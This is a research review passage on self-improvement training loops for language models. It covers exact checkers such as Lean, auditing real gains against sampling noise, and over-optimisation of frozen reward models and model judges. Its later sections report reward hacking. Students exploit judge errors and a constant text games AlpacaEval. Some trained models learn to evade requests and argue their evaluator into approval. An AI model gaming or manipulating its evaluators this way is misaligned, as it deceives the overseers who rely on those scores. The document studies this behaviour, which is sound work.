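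Comparing with the base model may overstate the loop's power. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model with ordinary instruction training, averages 46.7 on the same benchmarks. Qi and colleagues also tested two released Absolute Zero models on Knights and Knaves. They solved 5.1% and 8.5% of the puzzles, compared with 18.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qi and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't controlled, because the Absolute Zero models started from base models. It still suggests that skill gained under an exact judge of code doesn't extend to every kind of logic.

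Zhao and colleagues gave their student model a perfect judge throughout. Their main results therefore show that a self-improvement loop can work with such a judge, but not how much worse it would have done if the student had judged its own answers.

### Proof checkers

Mathematical proofs allow an even stricter check. Lean is a language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, a proof that if $a = b$ then $b = a$. The model writes instructions for the proof, Lean expands them into a complete formal proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the training reward is typically binary and depends on whether the proof is complete.

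Unlike an answer key, the kernel checks every step, so a faulty argument fails even if the theorem is true. It also needs no solution in advance, so a student can train on theorems that nobody has proved.

*CompassPlay* (September 2026) uses two copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built for Lean proofs, to work on 3,323 target theorems. One copy, the solver, attempts every target it has not yet proved. The other writes new practice theorems based on targets the solver has already proved. Lean checks the solver's proofs.

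The harder design problem is choosing the theorem writer's reward. A simple reward favours theorems that the solver rarely proves. *CompassPlay* instead estimates how training on a new theorem would change the solver, and rewards the writer when that change is in the same direction as the change from training on a proof Lean has already verified.

An exact judge of proofs doesn't stop the questions from drifting. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) describe how theorem writers tend to produce artificially complex statements of little mathematical importance. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement was worth proving. Chen and Li propose measuring the diversity of the generated theorems and steering the writer towards greater diversity.

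Lean also verifies only the formal statement in the code, so a person or another test has to establish that this is the theorem the author meant. This problem now arises outside training too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that such code is an important signal, but that readers should test it further when an AI wrote it.

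### Tasks without an exact check

Python and Lean can judge these loops because the tasks define success precisely enough for a program to test it. A request for advice about Paris doesn't. Given a reliable timetable, a program could check whether a museum is open on Tuesdays, but not whether it suits a particular visitor. For most requests, the judge has to be a person or a model, and either can be wrong.

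One hope is to train a judge where the answers are known and then use it where they aren't. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the first of these two steps in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions, using reference answers for the labels in both cases. Training to judge improved solving about as much as training to solve did. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% accuracy on six benchmarks after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve, and the version trained to judge wrote about a quarter as much text.

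Training models to solve problems improved their judging less reliably than training them to judge. When the models checked another model's solutions, training to solve changed the accuracy of their verdicts by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training to judge added 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, so the largest model improved almost equally either way. All of these tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the skill would carry over to judging advice or essays.

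The other option is to choose a judge whose mistakes differ from the student's. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measure a judge's value by its generation-verification gap, here the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers it approves. On the balanced sample of puzzles, Gemma 4B's gap when checking its own answers was about 5 points before training and 27 after, while Gemma 1B's was below 2 before training.

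Models in the study improved least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from a different family judged them. The more closely a judge's own solutions resembled the student's, the more often it approved wrong answers. Training models to reason strengthened this pattern, making them better judges of other families and less useful judges of themselves, perhaps partly because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

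These findings are relevant to the DNO re-implementation, whose open-weight judges came from the students' own model families. An unrelated judge of equal ability might have caught more of the students' errors. But Lu and colleagues used their judges only to filter finished answers and did not train students on the verdicts, so the benefit of an unrelated judge over several rounds of training is still untested.

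Judges helped most with arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, all of which have steps or constraints to check. They helped less with general knowledge and specialised science, which fits what Song and colleagues found for factual questions. A different model can help with those subjects only if it has knowledge the student lacks.

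## The Phantom Gains audit: telling improvement from noise and loss

Most of the results so far are average scores, which don't show which problems a student has learned to solve and which it can no longer solve. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) gave an early warning of a "self-improvement reversal", in which a student's benchmark score rises over the rounds while its answers become less varied and its wider abilities decline.

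They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, mathematics and short programming tasks. In each round, the model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and they checked these against the known solutions. One loop fine-tuned the model on its right answers, another used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two. At its best, the alternating loop raised Mistral's pass@1 from 61.8% to 72.8% on GSM8K and from 11.6% to 17.6% on MATH. Scores generally levelled off or fell after four or five rounds.

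Wu and colleagues tested whether Mistral had learned to solve harder problems by collecting the test problems that it got right after training but had got wrong at the start. They gave the starting model up to 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved nearly all the problems. Training had mostly made right answers more likely, as the theory of sharpening predicts. Answers also became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations used. This happened in every loop, among both right and wrong answers.

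To test unfamiliar problems, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on MATH's algebra questions, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell in both loops that used supervised fine-tuning. It rose with DPO, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. They conclude that the model improved on simple problems at the expense of hard ones, but a wider relative gap doesn't show that accuracy on hard problems fell. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the relative gap would grow from 75% to 78%.

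The test of newly solved problems also has a weakness, because the problems were selected using only one answer from before training and one from after. The starting model may have failed some of them by bad luck, and would then solve them when given more attempts. Measuring how often this happens requires running the same test on an unchanged model.

### A ledger of gains and losses

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this control on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model for three rounds using several methods and evaluated an untrained copy in the same way. Each round of the main runs used 256 problems from the same source, with no overlap with the test problems.

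| Run | Who wrote the training answers | What decided which to keep |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | The student | The true answer |
| Majority vote | The student | A vote among eight of its answers |
| Distillation | gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model | The true answer |

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) has the student write out its reasoning, keeps the solutions that reach the correct answer, and fine-tunes the student on them. Its judge is a fixed oracle that makes no mistakes about final answers. Many later loops are variations on STaR.

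To track individual problems, Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each one before training and after every round. A problem counts as solved at the start if at least half the answers are right. After that, its status changes only if the share of right answers leaves the range

$$0.5 \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{4 \times 128}}$$

which runs from 0.41 to 0.59. The margin is two standard errors, so ordinary sampling error seldom moves a problem from one side to the other.

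In this small ledger, the binary-digit result comes from the majority-vote run and the marble result from STaR. The other two problems are invented.

| Problem | Right before, of 128 | Right after, of 128 | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting binary digits | 104 | 8 | Lost |
| Sorting marbles into piles | 24 | 128 | Gained |
| Invented problem | 70 | 58 | Still solved |
| Invented problem | 5 | 40 | Still unsolved |

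Average accuracy rises from 40% to 46%, but the student has lost one problem for the one it gained.

### An untrained model that appears to change

Many evaluations use one greedy answer per problem, which should be the same every time. When Xu and colleagues ran the untrained model twice on 200 MATH-500 problems this way, it appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six. Its two solutions to one geometry question were identical for the first 1,523 characters, then diverged, with one reaching the correct answer of 180 degrees and the other reaching 120.

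The main cause is that servers process many requests together. The mix of requests affects how the hardware rounds numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced the changed verdicts from 16 to 4 out of 200. On the 128-answer ledger, the same untrained model lost one problem and gained none.

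Claims of new ability are even easier to get wrong. A common test counts a problem as newly solvable if the starting model fails every attempt and the trained model succeeds at least once. The untrained copy passed this test on 7 of 25 problems (28%) from AIME 2025 and 2026. On each of those 7, it failed all 128 attempts in the first evaluation and succeeded exactly once in the second.

Such results are bound to occur when the chance of success is small but not zero. If it is 0.54%, the probability of failing 128 times in a row is

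$$(1-0.0054)^{128} \approx 0.5$$

so a problem that the model missed in the first evaluation has an even chance of looking newly solved in the second.

Requiring two right answers would remove all seven false gains, but a single control is not enough to show that this solves the problem. Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, because every training run began with one. When they compared each evaluation with every other, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems on average, and on 13.6% in the worst comparison. Researchers still use the looser rule. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) counts a problem as newly solved if the trained model gets it right once in 256 attempts and the starting model never does.

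Xu and colleagues instead pool the eleven evaluations, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem, and calculate how surprising the trained model's result would be if nothing had changed. If all 1,408 attempts failed and the trained model succeeds once in 128 attempts, the probability that the one success would fall among the trained model's attempts by chance is 128/1,536, or about 8%, which is too high to count as an improvement. For two successes, the probability is about 0.7%, which is low enough even after correcting for testing many problems. When the researchers treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model, this test found no improvements.

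### What each source of answers added

In its 1,408 attempts, the untrained model failed to solve 10 of the 60 AIME problems and solved another 12 between one and five times each. The table shows how many problems in each group improved. It also includes a run that used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes answers that lose the vote less likely instead of discarding them.

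| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved, of 10 never solved | Improved, of 12 rarely solved | Improved, of the other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Majority vote as reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |

Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems in each run, while self-training improved 0 to 2. Even in a regression that accounted for each method's overall gain, distillation raised the odds of solving these problems nearly seven times as much as STaR did.

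The evidence is inconclusive for the 10 problems the model had never solved. Across all the runs, distillation improved five of them and self-training two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The audit therefore shows that a teacher helped with problems the model could barely solve, but it doesn't show that a teacher helped with those the model had never solved.

STaR's result matters most for the case for an outside judge. STaR and distillation both chose which solutions to keep using the same kind of answer key, which was always right, but the student wrote the solutions in STaR and a stronger model wrote them in distillation. Even with exact grading, the student's own solutions didn't achieve what the stronger model's did. In the DNO re-implementation, Llama's gain in LC win rate likewise fell by more than half without gold responses.

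The comparison has some limits. STaR kept between 205 and 220 solutions a round because the student couldn't solve the remaining problems, while the teacher supplied about 247. Some of distillation's advantage may therefore come from having solutions to harder problems, though supplying them is part of a teacher's role. STaR also ran only once on AIME. All the runs lasted only about 270 training steps and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Xu and colleagues conclude only that self-training didn't extend the model's abilities under these conditions.

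### Problems the students lost

AIME can't reveal many losses, because the untrained model reliably solved only eight of its problems. Xu and colleagues therefore built a second test from 1,163 MATH problems of middling difficulty for this model, which initially solved 711 of them.

| Training | Accuracy | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 55.0% → 60.6% | 149 | 106 |
| Majority vote | 55.0% → 59.0% | 145 | 88 |
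| None (typical result) | – | 10 | 8 |

STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points while losing about 15% of the problems the model had solved. Some of these losses were more than small changes near the threshold. In 20 comparisons between evaluations with no training, no problem's share of right answers moved by more than 23.4 percentage points, but 58 of STaR's losses and 60 of the majority-vote losses were larger than that. The set deliberately favours problems that can easily change status, so the loss rate would be lower on an ordinary mix of problems.

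The lost binary-digit problem shows how narrow a failure can be. The model had to write 199 in binary, then subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. It correctly wrote 11000111 both before and after majority-vote training. It originally counted five ones, but after training it usually counted six. Most of its answers were now wrong, so another majority vote would have selected the wrong answer.

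Distillation appeared to lose even more problems, 177, but Xu and colleagues exclude this figure. The student had adopted its teacher's verbose style, and after the first round 65.3% of its answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion, up from 16.5%. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, but this probably overstates the improvement because easier problems are more likely to produce short answers. The audit therefore can't show whether distillation destroys fewer abilities than self-training.

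### Can reinforcement learning add abilities?

Three rounds of STaR, which learns only from right answers, can't settle whether longer training of another kind would do more. Researchers have argued about this since *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with exact checks. The comparison used pass@k with large k, which indicates how many problems a model can solve at all. Song and colleagues had already seen pass@k rise for small k but fall for large k in self-judged loops.

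Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the starting model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

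Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found the same crossover with STaR. Qwen3-4B wrote small programs for transforming text, and an exact interpreter checked them. After two rounds, pass@8 had risen from 46% to 53%, but at 64 attempts the starting model solved 68% of tasks and the trained model 61.5%. The starting model also solved more tasks at 64 attempts in all four repetitions of the training.

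Other results favour sharpening. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the starting model could already solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 GSM8K problems that training had apparently fixed. This test has the same weakness as the one in *Progress or Regress?*, because a single greedy answer decided which problems the starting model had failed. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to solve problems by working forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning helped the model that knew both methods choose between them, but didn't teach the other models the method they lacked.

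The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL (Liu et al., 2025). According to Strozzi's summary, Liu and colleagues trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model that they periodically reset. Pass@k rose at every k, and the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never had. Strozzi warns that the starting model may have failed on those problems only because it was sampled too few times.

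That warning doesn't apply to every case. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its trained 7-billion-parameter model leads by about ten points on programming problems at every k up to 1,024. *AuXSpec* (November 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programs into conditions that a computer can test. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of problems, up from 85.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 33 problems that its predecessor didn't, and failed only one that its predecessor solved. An unchanged model would gain and lose problems in roughly equal numbers, so chance can't account for that difference.

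The answer also depends on the task and the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the model without reinforcement learning caught up with the trained one on AIME at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. On a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning let models of both sizes solve puzzles they couldn't solve before.

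Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, examined how this can happen. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. On the two hardest groups of test problems, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several steps into one. Fine-tuning only on right answers, as in STaR, improved the model faster at first but then stalled.

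The difference arises because reinforcement learning uses the wrong answers and fine-tuning on right ones does not. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the right solutions teaches the shortcut too. Reinforcement learning compares the two groups and makes the shortcut less likely, because the shortcut is more common in the wrong ones.

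Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The problems were hard partly because a length limit left no room for a step-by-step solution, so the starting model might have solved more with longer answers. Even so, training produced working methods from steps the model already knew.

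These results limit what the audit can show about outside judges. STaR used true answers but didn't train on failed attempts. The reinforcement-learning run did learn from failures, but it relied on majority votes. Xu and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning with true answers, the combination behind most of the evidence for new abilities.

### Checks to run each round

A team running its own loop can avoid most of these mistakes at modest cost. The audit cost about $3,200, and control runs, test construction and side tests accounted for 13% of that.

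- Evaluate an unchanged copy of the student in the same way and as many times as the trained one. The untrained Qwen model's false gains show why. A few repeats may not be enough, since estimates of the 5.8% error rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% with four evaluations and settled only at about nine.
- Sample many answers to each problem. On the set of 1,163 problems, the untrained model's single greedy verdict changed for 18.9%.
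- Count gains and losses separately, using problems that the student can lose. When Xu and colleagues trained directly on AIME, about 70% of the votes were wrong, but the student lost nothing because it had solved so few problems to begin with.
- Use enough problems. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 gains and losses, about a tenth of what a reliable comparison between STaR and majority voting would have needed.
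- Compare pass@k at large k with the starting model's. Strozzi's student looked better at 8 attempts and worse at 64.
- Record how many answers hit the length limit, which made distillation look like the most destructive method.
- Keep some problems with true answers outside the loop. In one reinforcement-learning run, the accuracy of the majority votes rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first and second rounds. After the second round's training, 95.6% of the student's test answers ran into the length limit, mostly through endless repetition.
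- Repeat the training with different random seeds. On a subset of 175 problems, majority voting gained 20 and lost 11 in one run, then gained 19 and lost 29 in the next.

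## When the fixed judge is exploited or outgrown

The answer key in STaR never misjudged a final answer, but the student still stopped solving some problems it had solved earlier. Most fixed judges, unlike this answer key, make mistakes. Freezing such a judge keeps its standard from changing but also preserves its mistakes, so every round trains the student towards whatever answers the judge wrongly rewards.

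### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 era. Tracking true quality would have required many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then optimised a student model against one proxy at a time. The gold model scored the same answers, but they did not use those scores in the optimisation.

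They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The change in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

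where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain runs out at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on 60,000.

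Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, for example, which is true only up to a certain length. Random noise in the judge can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Picking answers that score one point above average then raises true quality by half a point, so more selection still helps.

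Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-type training, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score.

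More recent theory explains how much the judge's own data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the data limit slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. With 300,000 comparisons, the most they used, the two limits meet at about 13 nats, and increasing $K$ further doesn't raise the bound.

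In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels for much smaller judges, and a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory assumes that the judge learns about quality only from those comparisons, so it gives no number for a judge such as GPT-4, which has also learned from other sources.

### Language models as frozen judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 students on GSM8K with language models as judges. The judge received a problem and a solution but not the right answer, and its confidence that the solution was correct became the reward. The table shows some results on unseen problems after 150 training steps.

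| Frozen judge | Student | Student's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, true performance didn't clearly rise before it fell. None of the 12 combinations of judge and student gained more than four points on average at any stage. The larger student gained 5.4 points in accuracy when trained with the answer key, so it could have learned more from the same recipe. The smaller student made no clear gain with the key either, so its flat score under the 7B judge is not evidence against that judge.

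The answers that the judges wrongly accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the student correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

A fault in the judge does harm only if the student sometimes writes answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests this with a judge built to accept every answer that doesn't put its final result in a box. A student whose earlier training had prepared it to write such answers was exploiting the fault by step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. A student without that preparation wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the fault. So a judge that looks reliable with one student can fail with another that writes differently.

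### Longer and longer answers

Length is the best-documented fault of this kind, and Direct Nash Optimization's answers grew too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their judge was Starling-RM-34B, the frozen reward model that the Meta-Rewarding researchers suspected of favouring long answers. By the third round, answers had grown from about 1,400 characters to 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The raw win rate was 57.6%, but the LC win rate was only 45.5%. (The paper's text gives the LC rate as 12%, which appears to be the gap between the two rates.)

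The remedy adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)] + \alpha\,[\,|y_w|-|y_l|\,]\big)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.02. At the start of a round both shifts are zero. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, $\sigma$ is already 0.88, so the pair has little influence on training. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, $\sigma$ is 0.12 and the pair has about seven times as much influence. With this penalty, the final answers averaged 2,045 characters, and the LC and raw win rates were almost equal, at 50.5% and 50.3%.

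The penalty largely fixed the length problem, but other problems with the loop remained. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 20.7% after three rounds with the penalty, compared with 18.1% without it and 22.1% after DPO on the first round's data alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* similarly reports that a length correction didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

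Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, look for the cause in the training pairs. A student's own answers to a prompt tend to be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the winner and loser averaged 0.86 when the student wrote both, compared with 0.64 for answers from other models. Such pairs are hard for the reward model to rank, which leads to overconfident labels like those that CREAM softens. Shen and colleagues suspect that training on these labels changes the student too much and makes its answers long and less informative, but they didn't test the causal link directly.

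Their loss asks whether the reference model agrees with the judge. Let $s_\theta$ be the log of the winner's probability divided by the loser's under the student, and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same under the reference model. Ordinary DPO uses the difference $s_\theta - s_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and AIPO replaces it with

$$s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

With ordinary DPO, every pair starts a round with a weight of 0.5. With AIPO, using $\beta = 0.1$ and, for illustration, $\alpha = 0.5$, a pair with $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = 20$ starts with a weight of 0.73, and one with $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = -20$ starts with 0.27. The student therefore learns less from verdicts that contradict the reference model. AIPO also rewards the student for keeping the winning answer probable.

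With AIPO, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers of about 2,000 characters. The earlier method SPPO, with the same prompt source and reward model, reached 38.8% at a similar length. Some of AIPO's effect probably comes from an implicit length penalty, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities under the reference model. AIPO also lets the student's past preferences influence training again, which could preserve errors that an outside judge would otherwise correct.

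### Judges that favour their own students

A judge can also overrate a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the copies against one another.

The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose the GPT-4o-trained student beats the Gemini-trained one in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above that. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the leakage score is 20%. The actual scores for Mistral 7B students were 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for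 GPT-4o and Llama, so not every pair of judges shows leakage.

Using a model related to the teacher as the judge reduced the bias but didn't always remove it. The score was 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers and 2.8% with more distant members of the same families. Much of the bias seems to come from style, since rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help.

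The most relevant result for a fixed oracle is that training on a model's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%, while DPO on its verdicts gave only 5.2%. The teacher's gold responses may therefore have inflated the final win rates in the Direct Nash Optimization experiments more than the oracle's verdicts did. However, Li and colleagues tested only one stage of DPO, and several rounds under one judge could cause more leakage.

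An answer doesn't have to address the question to score well. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted one constant text as the answer to every AlpacaEval instruction and got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The best verified model at the time had 57.5%. The constant text's raw win rate was 76.9%, and the length adjustment raised it because the text was short. The text made the judge misidentify which parts of its input were the answers to compare. Simply asking the judge for a high score produced win rates below 1%.

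Zheng and colleagues designed that text and refined it with an automated search, but training can produce a comparable trick without anyone designing it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, reasoned first.

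Students trained under judges that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern: their scores rose with the training judge and fell with the gold judge. Students trained under reasoning judges scored highly with both, which would normally count as success. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these students had learned to avoid the request and argue that this was correct, even though the judging instructions prohibited manipulative answers. One such student, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a version of Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4.1.

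When the training judge and a stronger judge can make the same mistake, their agreement is therefore weak evidence of quality. Here the training judge had learned from the gold judge, and the gold judge and GPT-4.1 came from the same developer.

### Verifiers that fail on new tasks

A judge that works on one task can do harm on another without visible warning. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models that read images and text. Each model wrote four answers to a question, a frozen Gemini model scored them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst answers.

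On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, one student's accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on unseen ones. On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, average accuracy across six combinations of student and judge rose by 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 on unseen ones, a decline that a team tracking only the training questions would have missed.

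Lin separates two possible causes by comparing the directions of training updates, much as Wilson and colleagues did for majority votes. Fidelity, $F$, is the cosine of the angle between the update from the judge's verdicts and the update from correct ones. Transferability, $T$, is the cosine of the angle between the correct update for the training questions and the correct update for unseen ones. In the worst case the two angles add up, so the judge's update is sure to point in a helpful direction on unseen questions if

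$$\arccos F + \arccos T < 90^\circ$$

In the MathVista run, the angles were about 40° and 39°, which meets the condition. In one MMMU run they were 68° and 72°, which is inconclusive, but a direct measurement indicated that the judge's update was slightly harmful.

On MMMU, correct verdicts raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 on unseen ones. Much of the problem was therefore that training on these questions did little for accuracy on others, and the judge's errors turned a tiny gain into a small loss. The loss is uncertain because the unseen set had only 200 questions and most combinations had a single training run, but the gap between training and unseen questions is clearer.

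Keeping only pairs in which the judge scored the winner at 0.9 or above raised the average result on unseen questions from −1.4 to +1.0 points and improved results in all six combinations. Requiring a large gap between the two scores worked badly, because the gap can be large even when the higher-scored answer is wrong. Lin ran only one round of training, so the method's effect over more rounds is unknown.

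### When the student catches up with the judge

A frozen judge can't improve, so the student may surpass it, as Llama surpassed its 70-billion-parameter oracle in the re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization. Even then, the judge is still useful if it can detect the student's remaining errors.

Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half the student's answers are right, 80% of the approved ones will be. If 90% are right, 97% of the approved ones will be, so the judge still helps, though less. But training with this judge removes the errors it catches and leaves those it misses. The judge hasn't changed and still approves 80% of right answers, but if it approves 90% of the remaining errors, only 89% of the approved answers are right, compared with 90% of all the student's answers, and training on them makes the student worse.

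In one of Wang's experiments, the judge was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. It solved 58.5% of the test problems, about as many as its student, which solved 61%. Before training, the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one about 70% of the time, so a model no better than the student could still judge answers. It lost this ability as the student trained against it, with the share of wrong answers it accepted rising from 55% to 99%. The student's accuracy fell to 46.5%.

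Researchers disagree about whether the gap in ability between student and judge determines how quickly the student learns to exploit the judge. Wang cites Kenton and colleagues (2026) as saying that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the student). Two of Wang's comparisons suggest otherwise. In one, a judge about six times its student's size was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more capable judge about five times its student's size. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a student with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

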